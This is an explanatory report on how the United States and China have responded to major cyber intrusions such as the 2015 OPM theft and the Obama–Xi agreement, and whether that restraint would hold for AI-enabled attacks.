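# How the United States and China Have Handled Major Cyber Intrusions, and Whether It Would Hold for AI-Enabled Attacks

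## What is the precedent, and what is it supposed to show?

The United States and China have accused each other of breaking into government, military and business computer networks for well over a decade. Since 2015, American officials have blamed Chinese hackers for stealing personnel files on millions of federal employees, hiding in the networks of water and power companies, and spying through American telephone networks. Beijing makes similar accusations against the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. As far as is publicly known, neither government has ever responded to an intrusion with military force.

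That record is the precedent. It is of new interest because hackers now use AI models for a substantial part of the work that people used to do, and governments' past reactions are the obvious basis for guessing how they will react to these AI-enabled attacks. The guess is reliable only to the extent that the new cases resemble the old ones, most of which were spying.

### What an intruder can do

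An intrusion is any unauthorised access to a computer network, whatever the intruder does next. A hacker who copies a town water company's customer records and leaves everything running has committed espionage. A hacker who steals an administrator's password and keeps it working for years without touching anything is pre-positioning, which means keeping access in order to disrupt the system later, for example in a war. Flooding the company's website with junk traffic, so that nobody can pay a bill until the evening, is a disruptive attack. Changing the pump settings until the motors burn out is a destructive one. Newspapers tend to call all of these "cyberattacks", which makes it easy to treat a stolen file and a wrecked pumping station as the same sort of event.

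Governments treat political and commercial espionage differently. The European think tank interface says that targeted states may largely accept political spying in peacetime. But Washington has long treated commercial espionage, the theft of business secrets to help companies, as out of bounds.

These operations look alike from inside the network. A cyberattack, as the National Academies explain, requires a weakness in the target, access to that weakness, and a payload (the code that carries out the operation once the hacker is in). Spying requires the same three things and differs only in the payload. So a water company that finds a hacker in its system can't tell from the break-in alone what the hacker came for. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a journal article about how hacking might worsen a US–China crisis, points out that hackers can also start using access gained for spying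 to prepare an attack, without any sign that the victim would notice. There is some evidence that this happened before the first of Ukraine's two hacker-caused blackouts, in 2015.

Investigators therefore infer purpose from behaviour. In February 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber-defence agency, and its partner agencies warned about the Chinese group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon. They wrote in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that neither the group's choice of targets nor its limited activity once inside fitted ordinary spying. Their conclusion about the group's intent is reasonable, and they gave it high confidence, but it is still an inference.

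### Working out who did it

Attribution means working out who carried out an intrusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide for members of Congress, describes how American investigators do this. They start with the techniques and malicious software used and what the intruder did, then look for the servers from which the intruder ran the operation. They add what the government and private security firms know about who would want to attack this target, test rival explanations, and assign a level of confidence. High confidence means the conclusion is beyond reasonable doubt, with no workable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, but someone else could have done it. Low confidence means the evidence points to one actor but has large gaps.

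All this takes time, partly because competent hackers delete the records of what they did, disguise their activity as normal traffic and switch to new servers between operations. Early guesses can be badly wrong. In 1998, during a period of tension with Iraq, intruders got into the US military's logistics and communications networks. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* recounts that several parts of the government had already begun preparing a response when investigators found that the culprits were three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor.

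In a more recent case, attribution has come more slowly. In November 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA and other spy agencies had found a breach, with early signs pointing to China. The hackers had used Artex, a security-testing tool built on AI agents that a Chinese engineer released in 2026 and that hackers later adapted. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by early December officials had grown more confident that China-linked hackers were behind it, and probably behind breaches at the FBI and the Agriculture Department as well. The officials were unnamed, and it was still unclear how much the breaches mattered. The Congressional Research Service ranks claims of attribution by how far outsiders can rely on them, and it places anonymous officials' remarks to the press after court verdicts, indictments, official statements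 and security firms' findings, in that order. The White House and the FBI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, and CISA declined to comment (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026).

A government may also know who carried out an intrusion and not say so. ORF America, a Washington think tank, calls public attribution a strategic choice whose merits depend on what the accuser hopes to achieve. A government must be confident about who was responsible before it brings an indictment or imposes sanctions, but it doesn't have to do either. This makes the public record hard to interpret, since a government may stay silent out of doubt, tact, or a wish not to reveal how its intelligence agencies found out.

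The accused government can always deny the charge. In August 2026, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian dismissed new American charges as lacking evidence. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that Lin then accused the NSA of pre-positioning in China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time, and complained that Washington had never responded on the matter. There is no court or inspectorate that both governments accept to settle such disputes.

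### What a government can do about it

The mildest response is silence. The next mildest is a private protest by a diplomat or a president. Public attribution is stronger because it risks the accuser's credibility and embarrasses the accused. In July 2021, the United States and its allies publicly blamed China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), its main civilian intelligence service, for break-ins through Microsoft's Exchange email software.

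An indictment names individuals. US prosecutors charged five Chinese military hackers in 2014. In March 2025 they unsealed charges against twelve Chinese nationals, including two officers of China's police ministry, as *12 Chinese Nationals Charged by US Justice Department* (Apostol) reports. China does not extradite its own citizens, so in practice an indictment mainly limits where the accused can travel.

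In a takedown, the authorities get a court's permission to seize or disable the computers and domains that hackers depend on. In August 2026 the FBI and the Justice Department seized the domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter, which officials said left both unusable. The clients of the Chinese company that ran the platforms included the MSS and the Chinese military, according to the Justice Department's account in Security Affairs' *FBI Seizes China-Linked Hacking Platforms QScan and QTRouter Used Against Critical Infrastructure*. The FBI had carried out similar operations in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to Fox 13's *US shuts down China-linked hacking tools accused of targeting NASA, federal agencies*.

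Sanctions freeze a target's assets and cut it off from American business. They can also interfere with other things two large trading partners want from each other. In December 2025 the White House backed away from sanctioning the MSS, reportedly to protect a trade truce, according to Just Security's *America's Cyber Retreat Is Undermining Indo-Pacific Security* (2025).

The next option is a covert cyber operation, in which one government hacks the other's hackers or something else it values. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, says US offensive operations have disrupted individual Chinese campaigns without doing much to China's overall capacity. Military force is the most severe option, and there is a separate dispute over when the law would permit it.

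The order is rough, because a takedown may hurt a hacking group more than sanctions on an obscure company do, but the scale is good enough to sort the main cases.

| Year it came to light | Target | Purpose | Highest publicly known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Files of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) | Espionage | Public attribution |
| 2017 | Equifax, a credit-reporting company | Espionage | Indictment |
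| 2023 | US infrastructure (Volt Typhoon) | Pre-positioning | Takedown |
| 2024 | US telephone networks (Salt Typhoon) | Espionage | Sanctions |
| 2025 | China's National Time Service Center | Pre-positioning, according to Beijing | Public attribution |
| August 2026 | US Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate | Apparently espionage | Takedown |
| Late 2026 | CIA, FBI and Agriculture Department systems (Artex) | Unclear | None announced |

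The last column gives the minimum response, since some of these cases may well have drawn a harsher one than the public knows about. Ferren and colleagues mention covert operations but don't tie them to particular cases.

The purpose column contains no disruptive or destructive attacks. The closest thing is pre-positioning, where the hackers had not yet broken anything. In a notice published by the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2024), American agencies described a shift in Chinese activity from espionage towards pre-positioning for possible disruptive attacks. But so far, that shift has not produced a case of the two governments dealing with serious damage.

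### The argument from precedent

The reasoning that leads from this record to a forecast is fairly simple, and it goes something like this:

1. The two governments have faced very large intrusions.
2. None of these led to military force.
3. The causes of that restraint are durable.
4. AI-enabled attacks will be similar to past intrusions in the ways that matter.

So restraint will probably hold.

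The first premise is hard to fault. The Congressional Research Service lists 44 state-backed hacking campaigns against American targets between 2012 and 2024, 15 of them Chinese. That is an undercount, since the list includes only cases the government has documented in public, and it omits the OPM theft. *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, adds intrusions into the Treasury, the National Guard and the systems police use for wiretaps. One might quibble with "very large", since these intrusions were large in how much data they took or how many networks they reached, but not necessarily in how much harm they did.

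Nobody can strictly prove the second premise, because it's a claim that something never happened. But an armed attack by one nuclear power on another over a hacking case would be very hard to hide, and there's no sign of one.

The dispute is about the other two. How long the causes of restraint will last depends on what they were, and the possible causes differ a lot. Perhaps both governments hold back because both spy and neither wants to outlaw the practice, a reason that could last for decades. Perhaps they hold back to protect trade deals, but a trade truce can collapse suddenly. Or perhaps they have held back only because it has been peacetime. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* acknowledges that academic studies have found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation. But when the article appeared in 2020, the United States and China had not been through a military crisis since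 they built up their hacking forces in the mid-2000s. It concluded that the risk of hacking setting off a wider conflict in such a crisis "cannot be dismissed".

The fourth premise depends heavily on what "in the ways that matter" means. If AI lets hackers copy more files from more agencies in less time, the result is still espionage, and the precedent seems to apply. The Artex breaches may be of this kind, since officials told the *Times* that AI had probably let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. If the same tools let someone shut off the water in a dozen cities at once, no row in the table would help much.

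These two premises also depend on each other. If the two governments held back mainly because past intrusions did so little visible damage, then premise 3 holds only while the damage stays small, and an AI-enabled attack that did serious harm would undermine both premises. If they held back because they feared fighting a nuclear-armed rival, they might still do so after a far worse attack than any they have faced.

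## How did Washington respond to the theft of US personnel files in 2015?

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US government's human resources department. It also handled background checks for security clearances, so its computers held a lot of private information about people the government trusts with secrets. Hackers copied much of it in 2014 and 2015. American officials then argued for months about how to respond, and enough of them talked to reporters that the debate is unusually well documented.

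### How the hackers got the files

Malware found later suggests that hackers were inside the Office of Personnel Management's (OPM) network by July 2012, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016). OPM learned of a theft only in March 2014, from a third party. Its staff watched the intruder for two months to assess the threat, while the intruder copied documents describing how OPM's systems worked. The staff removed the intruder on 27 May, but they had not noticed that a hacker had logged in on 7 May with a background-check contractor's credentials. That hacker still had access after the removal, and the most damaging thefts followed.

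| What the hackers took | People affected | When they took it | When OPM told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background-investigation files | 21.5 million | July–August 2014 | 9 July 2015 |
| Personnel records | 4.2 million | December 2014 | 4 June 2015 |
| Fingerprints | 5.6 million | Around 26 March 2015 | July 2015, revised in September |

In April 2015, after hackers had already stolen the files, a contractor on OPM's security team spotted suspicious traffic to a site called opmsecurity.org. The name looked official, but the site was registered to Steve Rogers, the alter ego of the comic-book hero Captain America.

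The figures in the table overlap, so adding them up would count many people twice. OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center* breaks the 21.5 million down into 19.7 million people who had applied for a background check and 1.8 million others, mostly their spouses and partners. The 21.5 million also include most of the 4.2 million people whose personnel records were stolen. About 600,000 people had only their personnel records stolen, which brings the total to roughly 22.1 million. The fingerprints belong to a subset of the 21.5 million. OPM (2015) first estimated that subset at 1.1 million and raised the estimate to 5.6 million in September, after analysts found archived records they hadn't examined.

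The Republican-led committee's staff concluded in *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) that the breach was preventable and that OPM had misled the public about the damage. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence similarly wrote in its *Cyber Aware Case Study* that requiring more than a password to log in would have cut off the hackers' continued access.

### Why a spy agency would want them

Security clearance files may record whether applicants have used illegal drugs, drunk too much, run into debt or seen a mental health professional. A foreign intelligence officer could use this information to work out whom to bribe or blackmail.

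The stolen files could also expose CIA officers, even if the hackers never touched the CIA's own records. OPM held background checks on State Department employees. Chinese analysts could compare those checks with a list of staff at the US embassy, according to HeraldNet's *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records*, a reprint of a *Washington Post* report. A supposed diplomat with no State Department file might well work for the CIA.

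The stolen fingerprints pose a longer-lasting risk because an undercover officer can't change them. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* also raised the possibility that hackers with this much access had altered or invented files, though there was no evidence that they had. Tampering would have made it harder to call the breach espionage. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Intel chiefs draw distinction between digital espionage and malicious hacks*, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told a House committee in September 2015 that the breach was the sort of intelligence collection America also does, because the hackers had stolen the data without manipulating or destroying it.

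### Why the White House didn't name China

On 24 June 2015 Admiral Michael Rogers, who ran both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, told an intelligence conference that he wouldn't discuss who was responsible. The next day Clapper told the same conference that China was the "leading suspect". He added that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did", and that American agencies would have done the same given the chance. He was the first administration official to publicly name a suspect, according to Federal News Network's *U.S. intelligence chief calls China 'leading suspect' in OPM breach*. But this was a very weak form of public attribution, because he was answering questions after a speech and the White House didn't adopt his words as its position.

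In July the administration decided not to formally accuse China. Officials explained why, anonymously, in SBS's *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game*, another *Washington Post* reprint. They said the forensic evidence left little doubt that China was responsible. But Washington's certainty probably also rested on intercepted communications of officials overseas, and making the case in public could show Beijing how the US knew. One official said that naming China would bring too little benefit to justify the likely loss of intelligence.

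Officials also regarded the theft as ordinary spying. The administration's other recent decisions fit this explanation fairly well. In 2014 it indicted five Chinese officers for commercial espionage. It also quickly blamed and sanctioned North Korea after hackers wrecked computers at Sony Pictures to stop the release of a film. Yet when investigators traced intrusions at the White House and State Department to hackers associated with the Russian government, officials kept quiet in public, as they did over OPM. The reaction seems to have depended more on what the hackers did than on which country they worked for. These are only a handful of cases, though, and North Korea was a much easier country to punish than China.

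Diplomacy also influenced the response. The Daily Beast's *Team Obama Knows China Is Behind the OPM Hack* (2015) reports that the White House was reluctant to offend Beijing during the final talks on Iran's nuclear programme, in which China took part. Once those talks ended, the White House had President Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington to protect.

Clapper later gave a different explanation. In testimony quoted in TaoSecurity's *Attribution* (2015), he said officials had made no definite statement because they weren't fully confident about where the intrusion came from, who carried it out, or who ordered it. This is hard to reconcile with "little doubt". Perhaps officials were sure the hackers were Chinese but less sure that the government had directed them. Or perhaps doubt was an easier reason to give in public than secret intercepts.

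### The decision to retaliate, and the trouble with every option

On 31 July, the *New York Times* article *U.S. Decides to Retaliate Against China's Hacking* (Sanger, 2015) reported that the administration had decided it must retaliate after all, because the theft was too vast to treat like a normal spying case. The article's sources were unnamed officials, and the White House announced nothing. The two accounts did not flatly contradict each other, since the *Post*'s officials had said they were still preparing options and the *Times*'s officials couldn't agree on one.

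Each option had a problem. Diplomatic protests and the expulsion of known Chinese agents looked mostly symbolic. Sanctions had been easy to impose on North Korea, which was too isolated to retaliate in kind. When officials considered them for China, the Commerce and Treasury departments listed many countersanctions that Beijing could impose on American firms. Criminal charges might expose American operations inside China, including thousands of implants that US agencies had placed in Chinese networks to warn of coming attacks. China might also respond with charges of its own, and one US security official asked the *Post* whether it would start indicting NSA employees.

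Officials also discussed stealing or publishing something Beijing valued as much as Washington valued its clearance files. The most inventive idea was to breach the "great firewall", China's internet censorship system, to show Chinese leaders that their control over political debate was vulnerable. But Sanger reports that any counterattack risked a cycle of escalation at a time when Washington hoped to negotiate limits on hacking with Beijing.

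Officials disagreed about whether the scale of the theft changed its nature. A senior intelligence official told Sanger that it clearly did. Rogers was less sure. At a U.S. Senate hearing on 29 September, he asked whether spying becomes something else past "some magic threshold", perhaps 10 or 20 million records, and said the government was still working that out. AI-enabled spying on a larger scale would raise the same question. In 2015 the scale of the theft started a serious argument about retaliation but led to no retaliation that the public could see.

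### The arguments for and against

The case for retaliating was mainly about deterrence. Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in The Washington Times (2015) that better defences weren't enough without a deterrent. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, told the *Post* that arresting and expelling spies had been an important deterrent in the Cold War, whereas a hacker in China ran no personal risk. Senator Kelly Ayotte worried that Beijing would take the lack of a response as permission to continue. Fairness was also an issue, since Washington appeared more willing to defend steel companies' secrets than its own employees' medical histories.

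In one question-and-answer session, Clapper expressed admiration for the operation but also said such thefts would continue until there was some penalty for them. In September he told the House that a muted response to most cyberattacks had created a permissive environment (Dilanian, 2015, *Intelligence chief*).

The main argument against retaliation was that America did the same thing. Michael Hayden, a former head of both the CIA and the NSA, said he would have stolen the Chinese equivalent "in a heartbeat". *Deterring cyber-espionage requires a more intelligent US approach*, a paper from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, argued that as long as Washington called its own spying legitimate, other governments would feel free to copy it, and punishing them would only invite similar punishment. The paper also argued that tampering with Chinese censorship could cause a severe crisis, because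 China's leaders would see it as an attack on their political security, which they rank above everything else.

The cybersecurity executive Jeffrey Carr objected on different grounds in The Christian Science Monitor's *Retaliation against China is the wrong reaction to OPM hack*. He wrote that the administration had shown the public no proof that China directed the theft, and that skilled hackers can imitate one another. He wanted the government to make its data too hard to steal and to fire the people who had left it exposed.

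The theft was normal, as Hayden's point shows, but Washington didn't have to let it pass. Throughout the Cold War, governments spied on each other and still expelled and jailed each other's spies. Senator Martin Heinrich made this comparison at the September hearing, and nobody there had a good answer to it. Carr was right about the defences, but a government can improve its security and also punish the thief. The fear of escalation is harder to dismiss. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, testified that because of that risk, decisions on retaliatory cyberattacks stayed at the national level, "just like nuclear weapons".

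### What followed

The clearest known harm was to American intelligence. Current and former officials told the *Post* that the CIA had pulled some officers out of the Beijing embassy as a precaution, though the agency declined to comment. CNN (2015) reported that intelligence officials thought NSA and Defense Intelligence Agency staff assigned to China were also at risk. Clapper told the Senate that his agencies didn't know exactly whose records the hackers had, and called the theft "a gift that's going to keep on giving for years". He also said he had seen no evidence of anyone using the data for blackmail.

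OPM's director stepped down, and the White House ordered a 30-day "sprint" to tighten security across the government. The victims got credit monitoring and identity-theft insurance, and those who sued eventually reached a settlement. Washington threatened China with sanctions that summer over commercial theft, not the theft of the personnel files. Xi and Obama then announced a deal, but Clapper told senators he didn't believe it required the two countries "to stop spying on each other".

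China at first called speculation about its role neither "responsible nor scientific". In December, the state news agency Xinhua reported that an investigation had found the OPM breach to be a criminal case, not a state-sponsored attack. The *Post* reported that China had arrested a handful of hackers shortly before Xi's visit, but American officials couldn't confirm that these were the right people, according to *China Claims OPM Hack was "Criminal"; Arrests Hackers It Says were Responsible* (Poplin, 2015). James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought they were scapegoats (The Washington Times, 2015). Some US officials suspected contractors for the Ministry of State Security who may have acted on their own, knowing that the ministry would want the data. If so, Xinhua's account was partly true but omitted the hackers' ties to the ministry.

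The closest the United States came to prosecuting anyone for the theft was the case of Yu Pingan, a Shanghai teacher arrested at Los Angeles airport in August 2017 after an FBI investigation. Yu had supplied hackers with Sakula, a rare piece of malware that researchers have linked to the OPM breach, but prosecutors never accused him of involvement in the OPM theft. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy over intrusions at several companies, spent 18 months in detention and returned to his old teaching job, according to Reuters' *Malware broker behind U.S. hacks is now teaching computer skills in China*. The judge also ordered him to repay nearly $1.1 million at $100 a month.

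### What may have happened in secret

None of this rules out a covert response. An official told the *Post* that Washington could sanction China without mentioning OPM in public, then tell Beijing privately that OPM was part of the reason. Zachary Goldman, a former Treasury official, told The Daily Beast that the United States might retaliate out of public view. Sanger also warned at the time that a response might not be obvious when it came.

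But these were only options, and there's no public evidence that the government took any of them. The *Post* reported in July that the administration appeared not to have retaliated directly or tried to destroy the stolen data. In January 2017, as Obama was leaving office, C4ISRNET's *U.S. intelligence director questioned in Senate over responses to cyberattacks* (2017) still referred to an apparent lack of retaliation, and Clapper was still telling senators that the theft was espionage and not an attack. A secret response could have worked as long as Beijing understood it, so the public silence isn't strong evidence either way. The leaks do show how far officials were prepared to go in their private debate. The harshest option they described to reporters was hacking China's censorship system, and none of them mentioned military force.

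## What did the 2015 Obama–Xi cyber agreement change, and how did it erode?

While its officials argued about how to respond to the OPM theft, the White House made more progress against the hacking of companies for business secrets, which it did consider out of bounds. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would steal such secrets to benefit its own companies. The agreement is the closest the two countries have come to a written rule about intrusions. Chinese hacking of American companies did fall, but the decline had started more than a year before the agreement, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

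### The pressure on Beijing

In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). That June, Obama raised the subject at length with Xi at a summit in California. The Chinese denied that their military was involved and said they were victims of American hacking. Edward Snowden had just begun leaking the NSA's secrets, which made the claim about American hacking awkward to dispute. His documents showed the NSA trying to get into the systems of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, according to The Day's *U.S., China seek arms deal for cyberspace*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report. Washington answered that it spied on Huawei for national security and not to enrich American firms, a distinction Beijing didn't yet accept.

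In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five PLA officers with hacking six American organisations in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) notes that these were its first charges against a state's hackers for this kind of crime. Many people doubted that the charges would achieve anything. Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution wondered whether they were just "a very sophisticated form of legal PR", according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*.

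Sanctions were a more serious threat, since they could hurt Chinese companies, not only a few soldiers. In April 2015 Obama signed an executive order that let the Treasury freeze the American property of anyone responsible for serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. By the end of August, newspapers were reporting that the administration was preparing to use it. Segal and Laskai write in *A New Old Threat* that the targets would have included state-owned companies and senior officials. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, took the warning to Beijing that month. In mid-September Obama told business leaders that the measures would show China this was "not just a matter of us being mildly upset".

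Xi was due in Washington a week later, and sanctions would have overshadowed the visit. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party official responsible for state security, to negotiate with Rice, intelligence officials and the director of the FBI. China also reportedly arrested people before the visit at Washington's urging. Outside experts with contacts among Chinese hackers thought those arrested had sold malware to the PLA but didn't work for it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*.

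This sequence was very likely a reaction to the threat. The threat required little of Washington, which by mid-October still hadn't sanctioned anyone under the order.

### What the two presidents agreed to

The agreement was a set of four points in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), not a treaty. The same document also covered ivory imports and tourism.

In the agreement's first point, on investigations, each government agreed to respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity, to collect electronic evidence, to curb such activity coming from its own territory, and to report back on progress. Each had to do this only as far as its own laws allowed, which gave either government an easy reason to refuse.

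The promise that made headlines was that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, to give companies a competitive advantage. Whether a theft breaks this rule depends on its purpose. Chinese hackers could steal a jet engine design for the air force without breaking it, but not for a state-owned maker of airliners. Segal and Laskai point out that defence contractors, and firms whose technology has both civilian and military uses, might therefore fall outside the agreement altogether. An investigator can also confirm that files were stolen without knowing whether the theft broke the agreement.

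The two governments also promised to work on norms, meaning shared expectations about how states should behave. They welcomed a July 2015 report by a United Nations expert group and agreed to set up their own group of senior experts.

Finally, they created a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, to meet twice a year, and a hotline. The hotline was meant for law enforcement and homeland security officials to discuss disputes over requests for help with investigations. It was not designed for two militaries in a crisis. The dialogue's American chairs, Lynch and Johnson, were cautious from the beginning, warning in *Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch* that China's "words must be matched by actions".

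Days before the announcement, Xi told *The Wall Street Journal* that the Chinese government didn't steal commercial secrets in any form. If that was true, the promise required no change. In *Reviewing President Xi's State Visit*, Bejtlich (2015) told Congress several ways China could keep to the letter of the deal while companies went on losing secrets. Xi might not count the army's hackers as part of the "government". China might say it was looking for bribery and corruption, as the United States does when it spies on foreign firms. It might also switch to human spies or buy the companies it was interested in.

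Still, China had given up the argument that all hacking was alike. Rollins and colleagues thought the text appeared to signal that China accepted, for the first time, the American distinction between spying for security and spying for profit. Within two months, China made a similar deal with Britain and joined the other G20 members in endorsing the same rule against spying for profit.

### The infrastructure pledge that never appeared

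The agreement didn't restrict spying on governments, so repeating the OPM hack would not have violated it. It also contained no direct promise to leave power stations, hospitals or banks alone, although newspapers had reported that one was expected.

A week before the announcement, the *Times* reported that the two countries were negotiating a promise not to be the first to cripple the other's critical infrastructure with cyberweapons in peacetime. It cited unnamed officials involved in the talks, one of whom cautioned that the presidents might offer only a "generic embrace" of the UN experts' code. That is roughly what they did. The code included a norm that states should not knowingly support activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" (Carnegie Endowment, 2016). The presidents welcomed the report containing that norm, but Bejtlich pointed out that they didn't agree to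 implement what it said about infrastructure.

The talks probably took place, since the officials were specific and Obama hinted at them in public the same week. But no draft has come out, and much of the other commentary relied on the *Times*. The *Times* also reported that the deal would apparently not cover the theft of intellectual property, which turned out to be the centre of the deal. Either the officials knew only part of what was being discussed or the talks changed a great deal in the last few days.

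Just before the summit, Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith explained in *Don't Get Too Excited About A US-China Arms Control Agreement for Cyber* (2015) why a real ban would be very difficult to write. The two countries organise their public and private networks so differently that they would struggle to agree on what counts as critical infrastructure. They would also have to restrict the hidden code that hackers leave behind for a later attack, which investigators often can't tell apart from code left for spying. Neither government was going to let the other inspect its hacking units to check compliance. Goldsmith didn't think softer norms would do much either, because "anonymity is a norm destroyer".

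Washington also had reason to be wary of a ban on pre-positioning, because it would have applied to American military hackers too. They plant code in foreign systems in peacetime, partly to prepare for war. Both governments therefore kept the option, though each resented the other having it. The two sides raised infrastructure again at later meetings of the dialogue, but they only planned to discuss protecting it and to help each other after an incident.

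### How far the hacking fell

The best public data come from FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant. Its 2016 report, *Redline Drawn*, reviewed the activity of 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations and the other 80 spread over 25 countries.

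FireEye also charted the number of active intrusions each month. The figures below come from that chart, as reported in Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*, Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, and a Lawfare article.

| Month | Active intrusions | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | About 60 | Mandiant exposes Unit 61398 |
| April 2014 | Over 70 | Prosecutors charge the five officers a month later |
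| July 2015 | 40 | The sanctions threat is about to become public |
| Autumn 2015 | Under 10 | Obama and Xi announce the agreement |
| May 2016 | Under 5 | The second dialogue is a month away |

The decline did begin in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, as FireEye stressed. But the table shows that the count fell about as much in the few months after July 2015 as in the fifteen months before, so something also changed that summer.

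Dark Reading described these numbers as attacks carried out in each month, which can't be right. If hackers had broken into 60 or 70 new networks every month, they would have passed the total of 262 by the fifth month. The chart must count each intrusion in every month it lasted, so the line can fall because hackers are breaking into fewer networks or because defenders are removing intruders sooner. The last few months probably also look better than they were, because victims can take a year or more to notice a break-in and FireEye could count only those found by June 2016.

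FireEye also mainly saw its own customers' networks. But it had a business reason to make the threat sound large, so its report of declining Chinese hacking is more believable than a report of rising hacking would have been.

The hacking hadn't stopped. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, including an American aerospace company, a healthcare organisation and several firms connected with semiconductors. At one American technology company, intruders gathered files on navigation software, apparently to steal them. It was unclear whether this violated the agreement, because navigation software has both military and commercial uses. FireEye's analysts said they couldn't classify such cases without knowing what happened to the data. In June 2016 a senior American official still wouldn't tell Reuters that China was fully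 complying (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016).

### Why it fell

American pressure best fits the timing of the decline in intrusions. The decline began around the time of the May 2014 indictment, and FireEye found the sharpest drop in the summer of 2015, as the threat of sanctions grew. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and later ran FireEye, credited the indictment, the sanctions threat and Mandiant's report exposing Unit 61398. The case for the report is weaker, because active intrusions rose between its publication and April 2014. Embarrassment alone doesn't seem to have achieved much, although the report may have made it easier for Washington to bring charges.

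Xi was also reforming the Chinese military in these years. An anti-corruption campaign targeted people who used state resources for their own ends, which would have made it riskier for army hackers to steal for private clients. But the reorganisation that put the military's hackers under a new Strategic Support Force came only on 31 December 2015, when the count was already below ten, though preparations may have disrupted some units earlier.

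A reform at home also doesn't easily explain why some countries were protected more than others. The security firm Kaspersky saw Chinese-speaking groups go quiet in the United States and Britain after Xi made deals with each, while their attacks on Russian targets rose by 300 per cent in two months. Other firms saw more Chinese spying in India, Japan and South Korea. One group appeared to switch from targeting the American energy sector to targeting Russian diplomats. This looks at least partly like a decision about which countries to avoid annoying. Kaspersky may have overstated the lull, though, because its competitor CrowdStrike still saw attacks on American companies.

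If Beijing did issue an order, not every group followed it. FireEye found no coordinated change across the groups. One kept breaking into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016 without changing its tools. Another seems to have stopped attacking American organisations but kept using hacked servers in America to attack Taiwan, India and Japan.

The most troubling possibility is that the hackers only got better at hiding. Dave Aitel, who used to work at the NSA, said, "You don't have to hack EVERYTHING if you can hack ANYTHING." Segal and Laskai describe a version in which Beijing was already planning to move the work from the PLA's hackers, who were fairly easy to detect, to more skilled ones at the MSS, and then got diplomatic credit for a lull that was coming anyway. Private companies can't easily disprove this, because good concealment and real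 restraint look the same to them.

The NSA could probably see more. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement, as quoted in Reuters' *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement*. He was accusing China of violating the agreement at the time and had no obvious reason to flatter it, so some of the drop was probably real. The pressure seems to have contributed more to the drop than the text, though the text gave Washington a promise to hold China to.

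### How the agreement came apart

The dialogue and hotline arrangements worked for about a year. Officials met in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016, roughly as promised. They held a practice exercise in April 2016 and agreed on a work plan for the hotline in June ("The World and Japan" Database, *Joint Summary of Outcomes*, 2016). By August, China's police ministry said the hotline was running. But at the December 2016 meeting, the two sides recommended meeting once a year from then on (U.S. Department of Justice, *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues*, 2016). Just afterwards, Rice met the Chinese chairman to stress the importance of "fully adhering" to the commitments (Price, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Ned Price*, 2016).

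Under President Trump, cyber issues no longer had a separate forum. In October 2017 they were one of four topics at a broader law enforcement meeting, along with drugs, fugitives and the return of Chinese nationals whom the United States wanted to deport. Both governments reaffirmed the 2015 promises and said they would keep the hotline, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue*. They hoped to make enough progress to meet again in 2018, but by then they were heading into a trade war.

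In November 2017 prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the satellite-navigation firm Trimble for commercial advantage and private gain. The charges didn't prove that China had violated the agreement, which covered only theft that a government carried out or knowingly supported. In March 2018 Trump went further in a presidential memorandum, stating that China "conducts and supports" intrusions into American companies' networks and listing this among the findings that justified new tariffs (Federal Register, 2018).

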